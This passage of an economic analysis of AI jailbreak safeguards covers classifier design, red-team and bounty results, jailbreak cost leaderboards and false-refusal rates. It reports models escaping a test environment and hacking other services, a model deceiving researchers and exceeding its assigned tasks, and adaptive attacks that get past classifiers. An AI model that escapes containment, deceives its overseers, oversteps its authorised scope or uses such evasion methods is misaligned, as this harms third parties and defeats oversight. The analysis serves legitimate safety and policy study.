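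More recent evidence from an AI company does support him. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI cut back the connections through which models in training might reach the internet, but kept some for purposes such as logging. It then had AI agents look for weaknesses in the remaining services. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one. OpenAI had missed these weaknesses despite its strong interest in knowing about them.

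The two accounts call for different remedies. If sellers know how weak their products are, requiring them to disclose it would help buyers choose. If nobody knows, somebody has to pay to find out, and a firm has limited reason to do so when the findings might only embarrass it.

But buyers can see when a product arrives. Anderson uses this to explain why software companies release early and repair later, or as he puts it, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He considers this policy perfectly rational in markets where the first product to win users tends to keep them. Businesses can probably switch AI models more easily than they could once leave Windows, so the argument is weaker for AI. But delay still loses sales, and pausing training for safety may cost an AI company far more than any filter.

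### When one disaster could end the firm

The $200 million loss in the worked example may be much too low. A company whose model helped cause a visible disaster could lose its customers, its investors and its legal permission to operate. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If a breach were certain to destroy a company worth that much, the best spend under the formula would be about $790 million, which would leave a risk of 0.06%.

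The company would choose the same $99 million as society if it saw even a 1.6% chance of its own destruction, because a 1.6% chance of losing $1.25 trillion is an expected loss of $20 billion. Ordinary self-interest would then close the gap between the company's choice and society's, which is a serious objection to both premise 3 and the numbers above.

It works less well for the largest harms. A company can't lose more than it is worth, whereas a pandemic could cost the world many trillions. If the loss to society were $10 trillion and the company still expected to lose $20 billion, it would leave the risk about 22 times too high. The threat also depends on somebody tracing the disaster to the company's model, which may be difficult if the attacker used several models and library materials.

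Embarrassing incidents have not so far put OpenAI out of business. In the July incident, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Investors were still discussing a trillion-dollar valuation a month later. These incidents were far from catastrophic, so they are weak evidence about what a catastrophe would do. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 suggests that a government may act before a disaster happens.

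### Conviction and reaction in 2026

Some people who run AI companies may care about what happens to everyone else. In the worked example, a firm that valued other people's losses at ten cents on the dollar would spend $32 million instead of $9 million, cutting the remaining risk from 5% to 1.5%. Fairly modest concern for others could therefore do a lot of good, if firms can keep acting on it under competition.

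OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence that safety measures can delay research and use substantial computing power. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold until 28 August. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimated that its new monitoring system used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

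Paying customers also bore some of the burden. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes delays to the model's development and release, and warns that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Those checks partly protect other people from OpenAI's customers. In late September OpenAI withheld an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Anthropic reported in August that it had paused some of its higher-risk training.

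But all this followed public incidents, and OpenAI gives the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons for slowing down. A firm without convictions about safety might have done the same, because it can learn from an incident that its losses will be larger than it thought. If the firm in the worked example raised its estimate of losses from $200 million to $800 million, its best spend would rise from $9 million to $19 million.

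The July incident also fits the theory well, because OpenAI's customers had protection that Hugging Face did not. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. The models involved were running without those safeguards because OpenAI expected the test environment to contain those models. It had a reasonable purpose in leaving the safeguards off, since they can interfere with measuring what a model can do.

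But the reply applies less well to OpenAI's other reason for slowing down. That reason was Astra's skill at hacking, and Astra had played no part in the July attack. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its internal evaluations could not rule out a "Critical" level of ability. The company already had rules for that level. The version dated April 2025 calls for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards, as Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI could be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

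Because the slowdown followed from an old rule and a private test, it looks more like conviction, or at least like a promise kept. But it came within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, when the public and the government were already watching, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have followed the rule as readily without that attention.

A second pause, in September, is slightly better evidence. A model in training had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Going by The Tribune's dates, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models around 20 September and resumed on 1 October. It seems to have found the error itself and acted before the public heard of it. It then decided to train such models without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate.

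The withheld model is much weaker evidence than it first appears. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Bloomberg quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on telling users what work it had done. Businesses would notice these failures and hate them, so a firm that cared only about sales might well have held the model back too, especially as it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later.

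Anthropic has also moved in the other direction. In February 2026 it withdrew its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, Axios reports. Its argument concerned what happens if one developer pauses for safety while others carry on. That may be a sincere judgement about how to make the world safer, but a company would argue the same if competition had made its promise too expensive, and an outsider can't easily tell which is the case.

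A clearer test would be a case in which conviction and profit led to different decisions. For example, a company might withhold a model that customers like because its own tests alone had revealed a danger to outsiders, while a rival was already selling an equivalent. If the company withheld the model for a year and lost contracts as a result, commercial pressure would be a poor explanation for its decision.

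It is easier to check whether a company keeps its safeguards over time. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which also meets the Critical threshold, at half the price of its predecessor. Help Net Security reports that Terra keeps the protections built for Astra. As prices fall, a company that pays for heavy monitoring will find it harder to compete with a rival that doesn't. If OpenAI published its monitoring costs every year, outsiders could see whether it still accepted them after a long period without incidents. They could also see whether it restored internet access during training because its safeguards had improved or because a competitor had pulled ahead.

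Conviction matters most where there will be no useful warning. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to improve its defences, and the world could bear the harm it did. If a company waits for a comparable incident involving biological weapons before it improves its defences, that incident may be an epidemic.

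## What each further step of jailbreak resistance costs

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security buys less protection than the one before. If that is true of jailbreaks, a firm that has satisfied its ordinary customers would have to spend much more to reach the adversarial-grade standard, so it has a good reason to stop. But if research keeps making resistance cheaper, firms might make their models much more resistant at little expense. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on this for two generations of its classifiers and for Claude Fable 5, on which it chose a much stricter setting.

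### Two ways to stop more attacks

A safeguard classifier scores each request by how harmful it looks, and the firm blocks those that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. With a more accurate classifier, the firm can stop more attacks without blocking more harmless requests.

Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of the same width, with centres four standard deviations apart. A better classifier puts the centres five apart.

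| Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked by today's classifier | Harmless requests blocked by the better classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33% | 0.01% |
| 99% | 4.7% | 0.37% |
| 99.9% | 18% | 2.8% |

With today's classifier, a firm that wants to miss one harmful request in a hundred instead of one in ten has to block another 4.4% of harmless requests. Missing only one in a thousand means blocking about another 13%. The better classifier catches 99% of harmful requests while blocking roughly the same share of harmless ones as today's does when it catches 90%.

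These numbers make the defense look better than it is, because a real attacker rewords a request until it scores low. Still, changing the threshold can only trade one kind of error for the other, so a firm that reduces both missed attacks and false refusals must have improved its classifier. If it reports only one of the two, outsiders can't tell whether it improved the classifier or just moved the threshold.

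Stronger jailbreak resistance has drawbacks besides false refusals. Classifiers use computing power on every conversation, and they slow down replies if the user has to wait for the check. A firm also has to pay the people who build and attack its safeguards. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Waiting for better safeguards delays a release, and strict safeguards keep customers in fields such as virology from using some of a model's capabilities.

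Some customers also object to the monitoring. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to look for new attacks. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's private questions.

Safeguards against jailbreaks use computation and risk a false refusal on every request, but a firm funds a research advance only once. A company with many users can therefore justify expensive research that slightly reduces the computation and false refusals needed for a given level of resistance.

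### The prototype that refused 44% of traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first generation of these classifiers. A language model writes artificial training examples, which the researchers then translate, paraphrase and restyle to resemble known jailbreaks. They train two classifiers on these examples. One reads the user's input, and the other scores the reply as the protected model produces it and can cut it off partway.

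Scoring the reply as it appears spares users a wait but is slightly less safe, because users see part of the reply before the classifier stops it. In an automated test, 117 of 10,000 attacks obtained harmful information this way.

The researchers put robustness ahead of convenience in the prototype. They offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (the range is about 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, so hardly anyone would pay to use it.

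Even partial protection can help a lot if the attacker needs many correct answers in a row. The best red-teamer got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues imagine an attacker who gets full answers at the same rate throughout a long process, and half the detail at the remaining steps. Under their assumptions, he has a 77% chance of completing each step, against 95% with an unprotected model. His chance of completing 20 steps falls from about 36% to 0.5%. They offer this only as an illustration, and a real attacker could often retry a failed step.

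The researchers then rebuilt the classifiers with much more detailed descriptions of harmless subjects, more varied training examples, new thresholds and a smaller underlying model. The new version refused about 1.74% of traffic under the same rules about weapons, and it stopped more of the attacks that red-teamers had used on the prototype. Since both kinds of error fell, the classifiers must have improved. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the red-teamers designed those attacks for the prototype and had no chance to adapt them to the new version.

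The better-known figures, 0.38 percentage points more refusals and 23.7% more computation, describe a third version that covered only chemical weapons. It reduced the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The rise in refusals amounts to 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic's research announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), acknowledges that it was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry. Because the third version had a much narrower task, it would be misleading to present 44%, 1.74% and 0.38% as steady progress on a single task.

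The researchers estimated the extra computation from Anthropic's list prices. The average conversation in their sample had about 19,300 input tokens (words or parts of words) and 600 output tokens, so almost all of the added cost came from having another model read the input.

On a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, about 14% of attacks succeeded against a model that Anthropic had trained to refuse but not protected with classifiers. The input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped far fewer additional attacks, but if the proportions of input and output were similar, it added only about 3% to the cost of classification, making it better value than the input classifier. An extra layer can therefore stop fewer attacks than the previous one without costing more per attack stopped, at least while cheap layers remain to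 be added.

The system was still not adversarial-grade. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version designed to block questions about chemical weapons. It held for five days, but by the end of the week one team had found a universal jailbreak. Experienced participants had spent about 3,700 hours trying to break it. Anthropic points out that instant automatic grading made their task easier than a real attacker's, and that it deliberately did not fix weaknesses during the contest.

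### Screening everyone cheaply

The first-generation classifiers judged the input and the reply separately, so they could miss harmful replies that look harmless when read without the input. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier* that reads both together. Red-teamers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt, but classification needed 50% more computing power.

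To reduce the cost, the researchers split the screening into two stages. A small classifier checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Frequent false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because each leads only to a second check rather than a refusal. In this version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

The final version replaces the first stage with a *linear probe*, which needs far less computation. While a language model writes a reply, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and normally discards them. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to give a score for harmfulness. For the researchers' example model, which has 27 billion parameters, this takes roughly 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model takes about eight billion, some 20,000 times as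 many. During training, the researchers average the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word does not set off the probe.

The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. As Butler and Finelli warned about stacked defences, a second layer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Cunningham and colleagues checked for this by comparing scores on jailbreak attempts, and found that the probe's scores matched the larger classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and cost less.

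To compare the four systems, the researchers counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got a system to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
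| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The "40x" reduction in compute in the paper's abstract is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the last generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. Part of it comes from newer models and more efficient software, which anyone running the older design could also have adopted. Anthropic's summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This is consistent with a 29-fold reduction from the last generation's 23.7% overhead, which would leave about 0.8%.

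The paper's title calls the system "production-grade", meaning cheap and unobtrusive enough to run on a live service. This differs from product-grade, since a production-grade safeguard could in principle be either product-grade or adversarial-grade.

The fall in false refusals is less impressive than the saving in computation. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 test on chemical weapons to 0.05% now. But the last-generation system in the table refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that figure is about a third. The new figure comes from a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and counts every query the system would have refused, so it may include some real attempts at misuse.

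The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. If the system had been no stronger than the last generation, they would have found 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Across the three newer systems, red-teamers found eight serious weaknesses in about 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the last generation. This is better evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helps, although the researchers also changed the questions and rewards between rounds.

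According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty hunters had found none that drew fully detailed answers to every question. The final version may well be stronger, but its 1,736 hours of testing came from the same kind of programme, which is a reason for more caution about the results.

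Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to test Claude Opus 4 under two attacks that had evaded the older classifiers. The model normally scores 74%, but it scored 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. The researchers warn that the loss varies widely between attacks, so there are probably others that reduce performance less.

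### Fable 5's wide margin

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked many more harmless requests than at any earlier launch, although its cheaper classifiers could have allowed fewer refusals. The company chose a much stricter setting because the model was far more capable in cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic describes this setting as a *safety margin*. The classifiers deliberately block some requests that resemble dangerous ones, even though the company believes they are harmless. An attacker who finds a slightly better disguise may then get answers to these harmless requests, but needs a much better one to get answers to dangerous requests.

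When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, originally Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, reports that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions and describes the safeguards as "stricter than would be ideal". The 5% is not directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries that the earlier system refused, because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, recorded the switch on about 8% of its tasks, mostly scientific ones.

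The fallback makes each false alarm less harmful to the customer, who gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), by the testing firm Vals AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the score fell to 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, which moved the model from second place to 94th.

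The fall means that Opus 4.8 had supplied about 40% of the correct answers, not that Fable 5 had become bad at science. A chemist using Anthropic's app lost only the difference in quality between the two models' answers, but a developer who connected to Fable 5 directly without turning on the fallback to Opus 4.8 got no answer.

On the Vals Index, the firm's overall measure of economically useful work, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The safety margin therefore greatly hindered some scientists but barely affected the typical business customer. This complicates premise 2, because ordinary users may not pay for stronger safeguards against biological weapons, but they may hardly notice them either. A firm can set a strict threshold in a field where few of its customers work without losing many sales.

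Cybersecurity misuse is harder to block without also blocking legitimate work, because attackers and ordinary programmers do similar things. After US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, the company added a classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. The company also says the technique had exposed no capabilities that weaker models lacked. If so, the change inconvenienced programmers and added little security, although it may have helped to reassure the government.

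### What the biology revision shows

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, fell by about 85% across the company's products. Customers could ask about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with much less risk of being switched to the weaker model, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the switch.

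The company describes the change as an improvement in the classifier. It rewrote the rules to specify in detail which harmless uses are exempt, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues reduced false refusals partly by expanding their description of harmless content, and attacks on their new version also succeeded less often. A similar gain is plausible here, especially since the launch version blocked almost all biology and so had obvious room for improvement.

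But the revision doesn't pass the test for a shift in the curve, because Anthropic didn't publish the share of harmful requests missed before and after the change. It does report that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could help either medicine or weapons. Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary moving as well as the classifier improving, so some of the 85% probably comes from a thinner safety margin.

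Commercial pressure almost certainly played a part. Anthropic knew at launch that the restrictions would frustrate customers, and promised to relax them as soon as it could. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* says Opus 5 addresses some but not all of the complaints about Fable. Anthropic says it didn't wait for a better classifier because that would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The broad classifier let it start selling Fable 5 to everyone else while it did the research.

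Still, a company that cared only about sales would have been tempted to block less, since drug developers are attractive customers. Anthropic kept blocking much of their work while it developed a separate route for verified researchers. Commercial pressure and better discrimination are also largely compatible explanations, because complaints about false refusals give a firm a reason to pay for better classifiers. The worry is that customers complain about the harmless requests a firm blocks but never about the attacks it misses. A firm can use a better classifier to stop more attacks or to refuse fewer customers, but only refusing fewer customers brings in money.

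Anthropic could settle much of this by giving an independent team both versions of the classifier. The team would set each to refuse the same share of harmless requests, then compare how many harmful ones got through and how long experts needed to find a universal jailbreak. If the new version did better, that would show a real improvement.

Even after the relaxation, Fable 5.1, released in September, still often refused tasks close to biology and cybersecurity, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). On one benchmark, SRE Bench, weaker models had to help with 195 of 262 tasks, and counting those tasks as failures cut the score from 22.9% to 10.7%. LatchBio, a biology-software company, found that the model still refused both dangerous and harmless biological queries. Many refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, so a customer without a fallback could lose that work.

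### How steep the curve is

The computational overhead of Anthropic's classifiers fell from about 24% to about 1% in a year, while the rate at which red-teamers found serious weaknesses probably fell as well. The published figures therefore don't show computation rising steeply with jailbreak resistance. It is hard to argue that computing costs now prevent a large developer from running such classifiers.

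Anthropic seems to have used most of this progress to cut costs. The final system cost 29 times less than the last generation, while the rate at which red-teamers found weaknesses fell to about a quarter of what it had been. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers were consistently more robust, so the company could presumably have spent some of the savings on a larger second stage. Keeping the savings fits premise 1, but a sensible engineer might also have stopped there because the extra protection seemed unnecessary for the models of the time.

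False refusals rise much more steeply, especially where legitimate and dangerous work overlap. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require growing the pathogen they protect against. If a vaccine researcher and a weapon-builder send the same request, no classifier can tell them apart using only that request. The firm then has to refuse both, help both or find out who is asking. Verifying researchers could improve the tradeoff again, but identity checks add costs, and an attacker might pass them.

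Most of the cost of the research is undisclosed. The 2025 paper has more than 40 authors and the 2026 paper has 29, but author lists don't show how long each person worked. The bounties were small compared with the overall cost, totaling only $95,000 for the prototype's red-teamers. A small company would find the research hard to afford, even though the finished classifier is cheap to run.

Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic, which chose the thresholds, designed the grading and decided what to publish. Outside firms have measured how often Fable 5 refuses harmless work, but their benchmarks include no serious attempt to jailbreak it. The least-measured part of the curve lies between a bounty hunter with a few dozen hours and a well-funded team with months. Measuring it would require attacking the same system at several thresholds, with several budgets, and recording how much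 legitimate work each threshold blocked.

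## How far firms have gone against jailbreaks

Outside testers have attacked several companies' models under rules the testers set, and the results can be used to check premise 2, that ordinary users stop paying for improvement before models reach the adversarial-grade level. If user demand determined how much jailbreak resistance firms built, firms with similar customers should have reached similar levels.

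### From ten minutes to seven hours

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025, covers two years of results. It states that AISI's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards, so no firm had reached the adversarial-grade standard against experts.

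The experts had to work much harder on some systems than on others. The institute compares attacks on two leading models, released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. On the first, a red-teamer needed ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. The second required a new universal jailbreak and took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

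Two models are too few to establish a trend, and seven hours is still not much. At $200 an hour, an expert's time would cost $1,400. But few people have the skill, so the task is harder for most would-be attackers than that cost suggests.

Companies made much less progress outside biology, partly because, as UK AISI notes, they build some monitors for a single kind of misuse. Even within a well-defended subject, some models answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak. Models with downloadable weights were among the easiest to jailbreak, and their developers can't patch copies they don't host.

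The institute also compared models' GPQA scores with how often attacks succeeded in its public competition with Gray Swan. Capability was only weakly linked to resistance, with an R² of 0.097, so it accounted for less than 10% of the variation. This supports the assumption in premise 1 that firms have to pay for resistance. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands a disguised request that a weaker monitor can't read.

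### What a universal jailbreak costs

The institute doesn't name the models it compares, so its results are of little use to a buyer. FAR.AI names the models it tests, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains how FAR.AI tested four companies' flagship models in the summer of 2026.

The 1,000 random attacks came from more than 100 million possible combinations of the group's mostly public techniques. One experienced red-teamer put together the 500 expert-guided attacks. The attacks had to work on a set of 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

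Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so each attack was first tested on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half of these were tested on 24 more, and those that passed that stage were tested on all 72, where they had to reach the 75% threshold to count as universal jailbreaks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one by random search |
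|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI describes the spread as more than a hundredfold, but the dollar figures come from two different calculations. The $58 is what the group spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The $14,200 comes from a more careful estimate of what an attacker would pay to find one. In that estimate, the attacker tries each candidate on a few requests, confirms the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first success. The estimate also discounts near-duplicates.

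When the careful method is used throughout, breaking Grok costs $102 to $206, depending on the domain, and breaking Gemini costs $307 to $581. The two strongest models are then at least 70 to 140 times as expensive to break as Grok and 24 to 46 times as expensive as Gemini. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, but the ranking of the domains changed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24, but under the careful method cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke.

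The $14,200 figure doesn't need to be reduced to $4,700, because Timm and colleagues had already applied the rule of three to it. But they report the same figure for every model and domain in which the random search failed, so it marks the limit of that search and can't show whether Claude or GPT is harder to break.

Biology stands out here too, because the random search found no universal biological jailbreak in any of the four models, including the two weak ones. Expert-guided attacks found ten in the older Grok 4.3 but none in Grok 4.5, even though Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other domains.

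Part of this may be due to the grading. People who checked 600 responses by hand found that the automated graders had missed 33% of the successful attacks in biology but only 11% in cyber. If the graders missed a third of all successes at random, a biological jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses are probably more common among half-successful answers, and the graders did detect the ten jailbreaks of Grok 4.3. Still, the test makes biology look somewhat better defended than it is. The comparison between models is more reliable, because the human checkers found no successes in a random sample of 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

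The prices assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools and leave out the chance of being caught. The first stage alone sent about 60,000 harmful requests to each model, and a firm that watches its accounts might notice such a customer. Timm and colleagues also didn't check whether the answers were correct, although they cite recent research suggesting that jailbreaks no longer make the most capable models much worse.

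Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*. A model meets it if no known or easily found combination of these public techniques reliably gets the model to give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Every defence the standard requires is publicly documented and already in use at other companies, so a model that fails is behind the state of the art. The standard specifies an attacker, which makes it a kind of adversarial-grade claim, but that attacker is about the weakest worth specifying, and a model that passes may still be insecure.

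### Attackers who adapt

FAR.AI used only attacks fixed in advance. It left out methods that query a model repeatedly and adapt to its responses, because they were too expensive to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

Such methods make a large difference. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), by an Italian research institute, tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, including nearly all that used fixed disguises. The attacks that still succeeded were mainly those that adapt over many attempts.

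GPT-5.6 did much worse in AISI's tests than in FAR.AI's. The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's documentation, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and the model seemed to lose none of its skill. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. FAR.AI tested the model after those fixes, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a few hours of an expert's time would cost far less than $14,200, so the leaderboard's lower bound is a very poor guide to what an expert would need.

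The same thing had happened with the previous model, GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in it, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. If an hour costs $1.50, that is about $1 million, or some 70 times the amount FAR.AI gives as its lower bound. Ordinary ChatGPT users are unlikely to have asked for this. The sum is still small for a company of OpenAI's size, and human experts found jailbreaks the search had missed.

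### A wide spread in one market

These results partly support premise 2. Customers did not push Grok or Gemini to match their rivals' robustness, so at least in mid-2026 a company could sell a leading model that could be jailbroken with recombined public techniques. But Anthropic and OpenAI made their models much more robust than that, which complicates the premise. If the weak models show what customers will accept, something other than ordinary demand must explain the strong ones.

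The gap might reflect differences among customers, since a bank may insist on safeguards that a hobbyist finds irritating, and a company could attract customers by refusing less. But buyers had little basis for comparing the models before FAR.AI's ranking, which makes this explanation less convincing. It also fits poorly with the results on biology, where even the weak models did fairly well although hardly any customer benefits from the protection.

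Differences in quality don't explain the gap. In July, F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security vendor, found that the average performance of the latest flagship models ranged from about 38% to 53%, while their scores on its security index ranged from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. In August, Fable 5 entered the ranking at the top for both security and capability, and Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom for security (F5 Labs, *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not*, 2026).

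An attacker who can use any of the four models in FAR.AI's test needs only the cheapest universal jailbreak, which costs $58. If Anthropic doubled the cost of breaking Fable 5, the attacker would still pay $58. Better safeguards benefit a firm partly by sending attackers to a rival, which may spare the firm a scandal but does little for the victims. The next dollar spent on safeguards would often do society more good at the company with the weakest ones, but that company has also shown the least interest in spending it.

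This argument doesn't hold when an attacker needs something that only the strongest model can do. In that case, that model's safeguards are the ones that matter, at least for a while. UK AISI expects any given capability to become cheaper to build and spread to models with poor safeguards. Until then, good safeguards on the leading models give defenders time to prepare.

The spread may also shrink. Timm and colleagues attribute the best safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, so a company that started late could simply be behind. A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third for security, with a score of 93.31. If that reflects a real improvement, SpaceXAI went from the bottom to near the top within a few months. But F5's test differs from FAR.AI's, and a model can improve on a known set of attacks without becoming much harder for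 an expert to break, so a FAR.AI result for Grok 4.7 would be more informative.

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the newest public comparison, a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, and iAfrica reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse still weakened under sustained pressure. Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes, although it also sells private evaluations to AI companies. Its co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that public scores will start a "race to the top". Grok's rise on F5's index fits that idea, but customers' complaints, government pressure or the company's own plans could also explain it.

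### The target Anthropic set itself

Some firms have written safety targets that go well beyond what users notice. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections and explained them in a report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, but it had not established that it was.

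The deployment half of ASL-3 concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main worry is that a model could help a person or group with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, build such a weapon. Anthropic's policy at the time required red-teaming to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. Help counted as dangerous only if it went far beyond what other available tools offered.

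This target is close to an adversarial-grade claim because it specifies a harm and a class of attacker, but it doesn't specify the attacker's budget. "Realistic resources" could mean a weekend or a year, and Anthropic decides what "highly unlikely" means and whether it has met the target. An expert who breaks a model in seven hours doesn't prove that the company missed the target, because the expert is much more skilled than the attacker it describes and one successful session may not amount to consistent help. A state weapons programme is more capable than the attacker the target was designed for.

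As with the jailbreak severity scales, measuring against other available tools means that weak safeguards at a rival make Anthropic's target easier to meet.

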